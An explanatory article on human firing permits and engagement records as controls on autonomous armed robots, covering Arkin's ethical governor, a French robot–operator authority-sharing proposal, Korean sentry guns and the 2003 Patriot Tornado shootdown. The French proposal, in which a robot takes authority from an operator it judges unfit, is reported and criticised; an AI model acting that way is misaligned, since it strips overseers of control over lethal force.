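# Human firing permits and shared records as controls on autonomous armed robots and swarms

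## What a firing permit and a shared record are meant to do

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition is based on function, so it excludes a drone whose pilot makes every targeting decision remotely. Some weapons that meet the definition contain no artificial intelligence, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Proposals for keeping autonomous weapons under human authority often rely on two controls, a firing permit and a shared information system. A firing permit is a person's authorisation, given before the shot, for a robot to use its weapon against a stated target or within stated limits. A shared information system stores and displays what the robots sense, propose and do, for the people who must approve, supervise or review their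 actions. The human manager, whom armies also call the operator, supervisor or commander, is the person with the authority to grant or refuse a permit.

### One engagement, from detection to shot

A tracked robot with a machine gun might guard the road to a fuel depot. At dusk a lieutenant in a vehicle two kilometres away activates it. She marks a stretch of road on a map, sets the hours from 20:00 to 05:00 and picks "armed person" from a list of target types. At 02:10 the thermal camera detects a warm shape 600 metres away. Software compares the shape with a stored profile and returns a match score of 0.87. The gun tracks the shape, and the lieutenant receives an image with a request to fire. She sees a figure with something long over one shoulder. She can ask for a second camera angle, refuse, or press "approve", which makes the gun fire a burst.

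*Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British advocacy group Article 36, describes the same chain in general terms: the human decision to attack takes effect through sensors that gather data and algorithms that sort it by pre-encoded target profiles. An army can demand permission at several points along the chain and store evidence at all of them.

| Step | Where a permit can apply | What the record can hold |
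|---|---|---|
| Activation | Permission to operate in this area, for these hours, against this type of target | The limits, the name of the person who set them, the software version |
| Detection | None, since no force follows from detection alone | Raw sensor data with time and position |
| Classification | Permission to treat the object as a target | The label, the match score, other people or objects in view |
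| Request to fire | Permission for this shot | The image on the manager's screen, her answer, the seconds she took |
| Shot | Power to abort | Time, aim point, rounds |
| Aftermath | Fresh permission for a second burst or a new target | The result, including any civilian harm or sign of surrender |

An engagement is one use of a weapon against one target or group of targets. Its engagement record is the right-hand column, filled in for that engagement.

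The army could truthfully say that a human authorised the attack whether the permit was given at dusk or at 02:10. But at dusk the lieutenant approves a type of target on an empty road, while at 02:10 she approves fire on a particular figure. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), identifies this gap as the core problem of autonomous weapons. The surroundings trigger the weapon, so its user does not know or choose the specific target, time or place.

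### In, on and out of the loop

The common terms for these arrangements describe a person's place in the loop of selecting and engaging a target. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves. An article in The Conversation gives the example of the American Patriot anti-missile system, which can select a target by rules that people have defined but engages only after a human presses a button. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can work this way, with an abort button for the operator. With the human out of the loop, nobody confirms the attack or can call it off, as with mines, the oldest example.

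These are not agreed legal categories, and writers classify the same weapons differently. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, puts Phalanx out of the loop because a human's ability to monitor and react is so much weaker than the machine's, and it treats the line between "on" and "out of" as a matter of degree. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, uses Patriot to illustrate the errors that come with a short time to veto, which is an on-the-loop arrangement. A weapon's classification depends largely on the mode the crew has selected and how many seconds it leaves them to act. Diplomats have instead defined these weapons by function. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target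 without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand. Under that wording, the depot robot is an autonomous weapon if the lieutenant's only permit comes at dusk, but not if she must approve each shot.

The loop terms also leave out the people who write the rules. The Conversation article separates a "policy loop", in which someone decides what counts as a target, from the firing loop, in which the weapon applies that decision. The lieutenant's permit does not cover the work of whoever built the profile of an armed person and decided that 0.87 was a good enough match.

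### The parts of a permit

A permit must come from a named person with real authority to refuse it. How senior that person should be is not obvious, because a general may have more authority but much less knowledge of the place where the weapon will fire. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) places the duty at the tactical level, the lowest level at which someone must apply legal judgement. Roff and Moyes do not count an order from a headquarters that plans the campaign as control over the attack.

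A permit can cover one person, one vehicle, a group, or every object of a certain type within an area. Roff and Moyes concede that "attack", the unit that the law of war regulates, has no practical definition. One attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and nobody has settled how far apart these may be or how long the attack may last. This matters most for a swarm, a group of robots that coordinate among themselves so that a person directs the group rather than each robot. Twenty robots spread over a valley could produce twenty requests at once. A single permit for the whole swarm avoids the queue, but it means the person decides earlier. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has tested this trade-off in trials with one commander and about a hundred robots.

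Sharkey asks that the manager have full awareness of the target area at the time of the specific attack and enough time to deliberate on the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. An image cropped around the suspect would not give her that awareness. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until a wider view shows a wolf hunting his goats.

Permits also become outdated. Roff and Moyes want a person to start the use of force while the information behind it is still relevant. The ICRC, in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and returns to civilian use before the strike. A permit to attack the bus should lapse once soldiers are no longer seen on board. A permit to attack a warship can safely last longer, because a warship remains a military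 objective wherever it sails.

Finally, the designer has to decide what the robot does if no answer comes. The lieutenant may be asleep or dead, or the enemy may have jammed her radio. The Conversation article raises the question of whether Taranis, a remotely piloted aircraft that BAE Systems built for research, would circle, fly home, or defend itself if attacked after losing its satellite link. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a related rule in the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, under which a weapon that cannot complete an engagement in line with its operator's intentions should break off or seek further human input. The first two loop terms also differ in practice on this point, since a robot with a human in the loop holds fire if it gets no answer, whereas one with a human on the loop goes ahead.

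### Who the record is for

Calling a weapon "transparent" doesn't specify who should be able to understand it. The person approving fire needs information in real time, and only as much as she can absorb in the time available. Roff and Moyes ask for a system that an operator can question about its goals and the reasoning behind its actions, with an interface designed for practical users rather than ideal ones in a laboratory. For the lieutenant, that might mean a wide image, the match score, a warning about other people nearby and the age of the data.

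An officer's chain of command needs to see the pattern of her approvals across many engagements. A captain might find, for example, that one officer approved all 200 requests she received, at three seconds each, which no single engagement record would show. The expert group affirmed in 2019 that weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command and control, and commanders have little basis for exercising that responsibility if they cannot see who approved what.

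Investigators and inspectors arrive weeks or years later and need more from the record: the raw sensor data, the software version, the exact picture on the screen, and some assurance that nobody has altered any of it. An army investigating itself may have reasons to remove evidence. Diplomatic negotiations have done little to protect these needs. The ICRC urged states to keep a draft requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The report that the expert group adopted in September 2026 still affirms human control and judgement but drops all four, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The agreed text therefore supports the permit more than the record.

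The public gets the least information. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans took part in individual attacks. There are good reasons for some of the secrecy, since raw sensor data would reveal to an enemy what the robot can and cannot detect. A government could still publish its permit rules, engagement totals and the findings of inquiries.

### Why people propose the two controls

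Three principles of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, apply to the lieutenant's decision. Distinction means she may direct an attack only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm she expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage she anticipates. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to check the target.

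All three depend on facts that change by the minute. The figure on the road may be a farmer, or a soldier who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands. The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons could be used against people in realistic combat without a significant risk of violating the law. A permit given shortly before the shot gives someone the chance to apply the law to the facts as they stand.

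Permits and records are also meant to establish who is responsible. Criminal law generally requires a guilty mind, which a machine lacks, and critics speak of an accountability gap when a robot kills unlawfully. *Warfare* answers in part that somebody still decided to use the weapon, but acknowledges that blaming that person can seem unfair when the machine did something she could not foresee. A permit names her, and the record can count for or against her because it preserves what she saw and how long she had to decide. The record may also be more reliable than human witnesses. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

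If a robot mistakes a farmer for a target, a person can save the farmer by refusing the firing permit. Engineers can later use the image stored in the shared record to correct the target profile in every robot that uses it.

The last reason is moral. In a statement that appeared in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the ICRC said it has long called on states never to hand life-and-death decisions to machines. People who hold this view could accept that a robot would make fewer mistakes than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier and still insist that a human decide. Even a complete record would not satisfy them unless a human had made the decision.

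### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control" for these demands. It means that a person's control over an attack should involve understanding, time and the power to refuse. Roff and Moyes derive it from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, without clear thinking or awareness, does not have substantive control.

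The first premise supports having a permit at all, and the second rules out most easy ways of providing one. Roff and Moyes derive four elements from these premises: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the context; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to some standard. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study from the Swedish defence research agency, Eklund draws a similar list from the wider debate and adds control over the context of use. Roff and Moyes write that deciding how much of each element is enough remains a political choice.

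The chief threat to the second premise is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Sharkey traces it to fast, automatic thinking, in which people suppress doubt and invent an explanation that fits the fragments they see, such as that people loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles. If the screen has already labelled the long object a weapon, the lieutenant starts from that interpretation. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in its *General statement* (2024), warned of "nominal human control" for this reason. Experimenters have tested whether approvals work as real checks.

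### The case for earlier control

The United States told the expert group that an operator who reflexively approves a weapon's recommendations exercises little if any judgement, and that automation can itself carry out human judgement. Firlej and Taeihagh call this indirect control, in which an army builds confidence in how the system will perform through testing, verification and training before deployment. Türkiye's delegation made a related point in a UN transcript of the group's talks, saying that it did not read the group's references to control and human judgement as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

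Roff and Moyes reply that, under the law, the people who plan or decide on attacks are expected to judge each attack, so a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order. Boulanin and colleagues take an intermediate position. They want to combine limits on the weapon (its targets, area, duration and means of deactivation), control of the environment, such as keeping civilians out, and human supervision with the power to intervene. A firing permit can provide part of that combination, and the other measures can reduce how much depends on the permit.

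The disagreement depends largely on what a commander can know when she sets the limits. A ship's captain who switches on Phalanx in open water, against objects arriving at missile speed, knows nearly everything that matters in advance, so early control works well. It works poorly for the lieutenant at dusk, who does not know who will walk down the road at two in the morning.

Permits also take time and depend on a communications link. A missile seconds from a ship leaves no time for a request and a considered reply, so The Conversation article accepts a human on the loop for weapons that defend against it, and asks for humans in both the policy and the firing loop wherever the tempo allows. Roff and Moyes also accept that, for systems faster than any person, timely intervention may come from another system or process. On land, the link is the harder problem. A robot that holds fire whenever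 it loses contact is safe for the farmer, but an enemy can disarm it with a jammer, and a commander who has lost a fuel depot that way has a strong reason to move the permit back to dusk.

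## Ronald Arkin's design for robots that need permission to fire

Between 2006 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed software to stand between an armed robot's targeting system and its weapon. The US Army Research Office funded the work with a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM. Arkin described the whole architecture in a 2007 technical report, which concluded that these first steps were "very preliminary" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*). Prototypes of the main parts existed by 2009.

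Arkin's design divides the firing permit into two steps. Before the mission, a person accepts the robot's orders. During the mission, software checks each proposed attack against those orders and the law of war, then sets a variable called "permission to fire" to true or false. A person can reverse that value but does not have to approve each shot, so the robot would still be an autonomous weapon system.

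### The ethical governor

An armed robot of this kind has a behavioural controller, the software that turns sensor readings into commands for its motors and weapons. Arkin adds a component between the controller and the weapon that every command to use lethal force has to pass through. He calls it the ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits.

The governor works from constraints, which are rules in a fixed format. A constraint can be a prohibition, which describes when the robot must not fire, or an obligation, which describes when its orders require it to fire. Each constraint has a logical formula for the software and a plain-text description for people. Prohibitions from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory and apply on every mission. Constraints from the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may or must shoot in a given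 operation, are stored in short-term memory and change with the mission.

When the controller issues a command to attack, the governor converts the sensor data, map and mission details into short statements, such as "target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the commander allows attacks) or "target is near a medical facility". It first tests the prohibitions against these statements. If none applies, it tests the obligations, and if at least one applies, it estimates the harm to civilians. If the attack fails at any point, the governor keeps the command from reaching the weapon. The robot continues its mission, and its planning software receives the constraint that caused the block, so that the robot or a human commander can choose another course. The governor repeats the check on every cycle in which the controller proposes an attack, so an earlier approval doesn't remain valid when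 the scene changes.

Arkin told Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation that interviewed him, that he starts by assuming the robot may never use its weapon. In addition to the prohibitions, he looks for an obligation to fire, because an obligation means that someone has ordered the shot and can answer for it.

### The decision rule

Arkin's algorithm amounts to this rule, where G is the governor's permission to fire:

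G = A ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

The symbol ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". A is true if a commander has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and a person has assumed responsibility. λ is the perception software's certainty about what the target is, and τ is the threshold that someone sets before the mission. F₁ to Fₘ are the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the active obligations. P is true if at least one way of attacking keeps the expected civilian harm within the limit.

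The robot may fire only if it has authority, has identified its target with enough certainty, breaks no prohibition, fulfils at least one obligation and can keep civilian harm within the limit. A single prohibition overrides any number of obligations, so the robot always holds fire when the two conflict.

### Estimating harm to civilians

To find P, the software begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through the positions from which the robot could release that weapon, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the deaths and damage from each of the rest. It keeps the position with the lowest total and checks that total against a table of the collateral damage each target priority justifies. The table allows none for priority 1, a low level for priority 2, a medium level for priorities 3 and 4, and a high level for priority 5. If the harm is too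 great, the software tries the next most effective weapon, and if none passes, the governor blocks the attack. Arkin's team invented the numbers for its demonstrations.

One of the team's simulations placed a priority 2 enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and an occupied taxi. The software rejected a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital. It then found a position that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and approved the attack.

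The algorithm stops at the first weapon that passes. The simulated aircraft also carried Hellfire missiles, with an assumed danger radius for civilians of 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb, but the software would not try a missile once the bomb had passed. A commander might still have chosen the bomb, because its assumed effectiveness against a convoy was 90%, compared with only 20% for the missile, but one taking constant care to spare civilians would have compared the two. The estimate also covers only one attack at a time. In a swarm, twenty robots could each stay within the "low" limit while their attacks together caused more harm than a commander would have accepted.

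### What the operator must accept before a mission

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes the second main component, the responsibility advisor. The operator uses this program to take responsibility for the robot before it leaves. She enters her name, military ID number and date of last training, which the program checks against a military database. She then picks a mission from a list that a superior has already approved. The screen presents the mission's obligations to fire one at a time, with the reasons for each and news reports of comparable cases, and she has to accept every obligation. The program shows prohibitions only if they have changed since her training, because she should already know the unchanged ones. She types her name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the constraints to the governor.

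In the full design, unlike in the prototype, the operator would also read ethicists' judgements on similar past missions and would have to confirm that she had considered them. The explanations should show how military necessity arises, how the robot tells who is a combatant and how it will keep its response proportionate.

The design gives the operator better information than most weapon users get, and it leaves a record of who accepted what. But a ticked box is weak evidence that the operator understood the obligations. Someone who has flown the same mission many times can click through them in seconds, and the program would record the same acceptance as it would for someone who had studied each one.

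### Overrides and two keys

The operator can reverse the governor's answer, whether it permits or forbids firing. Arkin and colleagues express this with the exclusive OR, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. If G is the governor's answer and H is the human override, the final permission is G ⊕ H.

| Governor's answer | Human override | Result | Who must act |
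|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Weapon cannot fire | Nobody |
| Do not fire | Yes | Weapon can fire | Two people, each with a code |
| Fire | No | Weapon fires | Nobody |
| Fire | Yes | Weapon cannot fire | One person, at once |

Stopping an attack works like an emergency stop. Forcing one through is deliberately slow and takes two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior. The screen shows each prohibition the attack would break, with an explanation, and the operator must tick each one off. The system then notifies higher authorities, military lawyers and international authorities, so that anyone who forces an attack knows outsiders will hear of it immediately. Even so, Arkin and colleagues don't recommend the option, and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out so that the robot can only err towards holding fire.

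Two keys also protect the prohibitions in long-term memory, because deleting a prohibition would amount to overriding it on every later mission. The rules of engagement in short-term memory change too often to require two keys, so the operator reviews them before each mission instead.

The exclusive OR has a flaw that the two-key rule has to cover. Suppose the lieutenant blocks an attack that the governor has approved, and her override stays switched on. A child then walks into view, and the governor's output changes to forbid firing. By the table alone, the two refusals cancel out and the weapon can fire. The software would have to cancel her override, or require the second key, whenever the governor's output changed. Two separate switches, either of which could stop the weapon, would be safer than one that reverses the governor's output.

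### A funeral in a cemetery

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. Arkin's team used this case to demonstrate the responsibility advisor and the governor, and the two demonstrations together cover the whole system.

The operator logs in and selects a mission called "Taliban Muster in Cemetery". The advisor tells her that the robot must fire on enemy targets but must not fire on any near cultural property. She accepts and types her name. A simulated drone armed with missiles and bombs then flies a set route over two kill zones, one containing a cemetery. It detects the muster (a gathering of troops) and identifies it as enemy. The team had set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so it issues a command to attack.

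The governor generates four statements about the target: it is within the kill zone, it has a confirmed identity, it is near a cultural landmark, and it is a muster. The governor then retrieves the active prohibitions, one of which forbids attacking an identified target close to a cultural landmark. The team counted cemeteries as cultural landmarks. Because this prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack without testing the obligations or estimating the harm, reports the reason, and the drone flies on. To attack anyway, the operator would need her superior's code as well as her own, and lawyers would receive a notice.

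The result matches what American commanders decided. It is the easiest kind of case for such software, since a map can mark a cemetery. The hard part was confidently identifying the people at the graveside as enemy troops, and the simulation supplied that identification. Arkin acknowledged that accurate identification in combat was a major assumption of the research. The team tested the advisor only by having an experimenter pose as a new user to see whether the right obligations and prohibitions appeared. It planned experiments to test whether operators who used the advisor would follow the law more closely than those who didn't.

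### Authority that passes both ways

Arkin's robot can refuse to fire, but it never takes charge of its operator. In 2012 a French team, Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, proposed in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* that robot and operator should each be able to take authority from the other, under a contract with clauses drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Each would monitor the other, and whichever broke a clause would lose authority and bear responsibility for the consequences. If one noticed the other aiming at a civilian and did nothing, it would share the blame equally.

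The robot could take over small tasks the operator had neglected, such as returning to base when fuel ran low. It could also take over when it detected that the operator was too tired, stressed or distracted to carry out the mission. Gros and colleagues recognised that punishing a robot makes little sense, so a human who broke the contract would go before a court, while a robot that did so would be "treated" by replacing the faulty program or part.

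The team had not tested any of this. They had built two simulated battlefield scenarios in which people throw rocks or plant explosives, and planned to induce the operator to behave immorally so that the robot would have to intervene. But the software could not yet observe the operator. The researchers were instead writing advance judgements of particular actions, which the robot would use to recognise misconduct. Detecting an order for a forbidden attack is close to what Arkin's governor does. The proposed experiment would not have addressed the much harder problem of deciding whether someone is unfit to command.

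The proposal also lets the operator decide in some cases and the robot in others, and these cases can overlap. Gros and colleagues want the operator to decide when rules conflict, with the robot supplying information and acting as an "ethical handrail", but they want the robot to take over when the operator breaks a rule. An operator who resolves a conflict between two rules will often break one of them, so the robot would need some way to tell these hard choices from violations that call for it to take over.

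### Can software contain the rules of war?

Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that most of his work uses first-order predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, and that the logic need not go deep because so much is already explicit. That is fair for rules about places and times, but even the cemetery rule changed when it was coded. Its plain-text description forbids attacks on cultural property, while its formula forbids attacks on targets near it, so someone had to choose the word "near" and then a distance.

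In a chapter published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin himself listed four reasons why ethical rules are hard to program: they are abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, the actions they call for are often vague, and they conflict with each other. The governor handles conflicts between rules by putting prohibitions first. Gros and colleagues give the example of a soldier who has orders to neutralise anyone armed and never to hurt a civilian, and who then meets an armed civilian. Arkin's robot would hold fire, provided its sensors had correctly identified the person as a civilian.

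Proportionality is much harder, and the governor replaces the commander's judgement with the table of priorities and harm levels. The person who fills in the table and the person who gives a convoy priority 2 rather than 3 judge proportionality in general terms, before anyone knows about the taxi.

Some philosophers reject the project altogether. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes to Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser the view that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code and that machines cannot act for the right reasons, but it rejects that argument as flawed. A coded list of prohibitions can save lives even if it covers a small part of the law, so long as a person also judges each attack. If the code replaces that person, every gap in it matters. Arkin's design leans towards replacing the person, since nobody has to look at the target before the robot fires. In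 the UNODA chapter, he thought that battlefield use was probably still a decade or two away.

A more modest approach puts the rules in the robot's orders. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, proposes mission orders that a machine can read and check. The orders include no-fly zones, time limits and "permission prerequisites", so that people can supervise a robot without constant contact. The US Naval Postgraduate School, where Brutzman, Blais and colleagues work, says the goal is to show logically that human-approved orders contain no ambiguity or contradiction. A permission prerequisite can require a new human decision at a chosen point in the mission, and so can software from 2026 that ties an approval to one threat. Orders that pass the logical checks may still be wrong.

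### Sparrow's objection about responsibility

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial if an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers may have warned of the risk, and if the machine learns from experience, they could neither predict nor control what it did, just as parents cannot control their grown children. The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine, as an artillery officer accepts that shells go astray, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame her if the machine truly chooses its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such robots to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but understand too little to bear the blame. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can fairly be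 held responsible for each death.

Sparrow thinks requiring humans to approve each shot would only postpone the problem. Approval takes time and depends on a vulnerable communications link, so he expects an army whose robots wait for it to be at a disadvantage against one whose robots don't.

Arkin and colleagues reply that responsibility becomes clear if people accept it explicitly at every stage. The operator accepts responsibility for the mission, the people who wrote the constraints answer for them, and two named people answer for any override. Their robot also lacks the kind of freedom Sparrow worries about. Its rules are explicit and people can inspect them. Any learning that changes the rules happens between missions and must be explained to the operator before the next one. Arkin and colleagues admit that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of blame.

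This is a good answer for a robot that follows fixed, readable rules, and Sparrow accepts that existing weapons raise no new problem of responsibility. It is less convincing for errors of perception. If the drone mistakes a wedding for a gathering of troops, every constraint may work as written while the error lies in the certainty score λ, which the operator never had the chance to examine. Her typed name shows that she agreed to take the blame, but Sparrow asks whether it is fair to hold her to that agreement.

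Champagne and Tonkens argue in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the robot does. The condition about standing matters because a general who volunteers is in a very different position from a junior operator who must tick the boxes to do her job. A defence minister might be a better signatory than either. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead argues that future military robots could themselves deserve blame.

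People may already be inclined to blame the machine. Hellström's *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots* describes an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a delivery robot more for its mistakes when it decided for itself whether to continue than when it asked a human to confirm. This is a practical reason to prefer Arkin's signature to the French contract, because a contract that formally lists the robot as a responsible party lets an army blame the robot and respond with only a software update.

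Sparrow later raised a different objection, that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy combatants they kill. Requiring a signature would not resolve this objection. However, *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, argues that accepted weapons fail in the same way.

### Does a veto by the machine help the human decide?

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), Arkin's final report to the Army, describes an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. The typical respondent was a young Western man with a positive attitude to robots, so the results are weak evidence of public opinion at large. The survey found that 56% considered it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life, while 59% thought such a robot should have the right to refuse an order it found unethical. Both answers fit a robot that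 can block a human's attack but cannot start one, though the robot Arkin built was allowed to do more than that.

In that narrower form, the veto supplements the human decision. The robot can fire only if a person permits it and the software does not block it, and a frightened or vengeful soldier needs a second person to override the software. However, the software will sometimes block a lawful attack that soldiers need.

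In Arkin's full design, the robot fires unless someone stops it once the governor has approved an attack. Because the governor software checks for hospitals and cemeteries, the operator may reasonably assume that it has checked everything that matters, and automation bias would strengthen that assumption. The system's wording also discourages her from intervening. It treats an approved attack as one that the robot is "obligated" to carry out, and if she stops it, she sees a list of the obligations she is neglecting. She can press the stop button at once, but the screen presents a decision to spare someone as a failure to follow orders. A better screen would show her what the governor had not checked.

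The French proposal carries more risk than Arkin's design, because Gros and colleagues let the robot take over when the operator can no longer carry out the mission. If the robot then holds fire and calls for another officer, the takeover protects people in the same way as Arkin's block. But if it continues the mission with its weapon enabled, it can fire without a human permit once it has classified the operator as unfit to give one.

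## Fielded systems: Korean sentry guns, Patriot missiles and the Lavender target lists

Arkin demonstrated his governor in simulation. Meanwhile, armies have fielded machines that find or select targets, with a person somewhere in the process. South Korea has reportedly placed sentry guns on its northern border. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war in 2003. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved air strikes on people listed by software called Lavender.

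### Sentry guns on the Korean border

Samsung Techwin, a South Korean arms maker, and Korea University developed the SGR-A1, a fixed gun meant to replace human guards along the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. The government began funding it in 2003, and prototypes existed by 2006. Cameras find and track a person, a laser measures the distance, and voice recognition checks for an access code. If the person does not give it within a short time, the gun can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets, or use a machine gun or grenade launcher. An operator can override the gun and speak to the person through a loudspeaker.

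The gun's target profile covers anyone who enters the zone, because the system is set to treat them all as enemies. A North Korean soldier who has walked south to surrender will not know the code. The operator alone must therefore distinguish lawful targets from people who must not be attacked, and how far this protects them depends on whether the gun can fire without her.

Sources disagree on whether the gun can fire automatically. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University reported that a soldier could fire it, or that it could fire itself in a fully automatic mode. In 2010 Samsung Techwin spokesman Huh Kwang-hak, responding to a Popular Science article, said the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different versions, or if the army has disabled a mode that the maker built. Outsiders cannot check because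 the project is highly classified, and even the number of guns in service is unknown.

The sales literature for a rival family of guns, made by the Korean company DoDaam, is no clearer. The online military equipment catalogue Army Guide lists the original aEgis robot with "Manual/Auto Firing" and a dual safety. Its entry for the next model, *Super aEgis I Robot*, lists "Manual/Autonomous Firing" but also describes a gun that "remotely fires on demand".

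The later Super aEgis II can detect a person at 3,000 metres by day and 2,200 metres at night, and can hit an individual at 2,000 metres with its first burst. According to StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, the gun normally alerts a remote operator, who verifies what the sensors have found and decides whether it justifies opening fire. The operator's decision is a firing permit for one engagement, though the word "normally" implies that the gun may not always work this way. StrategyPage also mentions a "system problem" with the gun, but South Korea has not disclosed the details.

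An operator on this border may have plenty of time. A person walking at five kilometres an hour needs about 36 minutes to cover 3,000 metres, and the gun's loudspeaker can carry a warning the whole distance. Someone who appears from nearby cover leaves much less time, but the case for an automatic mode here must rest mostly on saving manpower. The SGR-A1's video recorder stores up to 60 days of footage, which is enough for a prompt inquiry, but an investigator who arrived in the third month would need someone to have made a copy.

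### Patriot's two firing modes

Patriot, the American anti-missile system, needs a human to approve firing only in its semi-automatic mode. In automatic mode it can fire without approval, but the operator supervises it and can still abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered air, where objects are easier to misidentify. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for a person to take part in every step, and the Army came to rely on it because it appeared to have worked.

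For the 2003 Iraq war, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units and its allies another 22. They were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that they engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. Patriot crews also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. FlightGlobal reported a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it.

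### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

A British Tornado returning from Iraq was descending to its base in Kuwait, at nearly 18,000 feet. The crew of a Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol on their display for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. A Patriot screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, MIT Technology Review explained, so the crew saw nothing that looked like an aeroplane. The battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) system sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer with a code, and received no reply. The crew launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

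The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributory causes. The computer recognised missiles partly by their flight profile, and its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq.

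The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The board thought that with it they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without a working IFF. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from other units, not that it fired by itself.

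The crew approved the firing under rules that allowed the battery to fire in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence does not state the firing mode, but the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating protocol in the war as largely automatic. The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may cover different parts of the engagement. FlightGlobal reports that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

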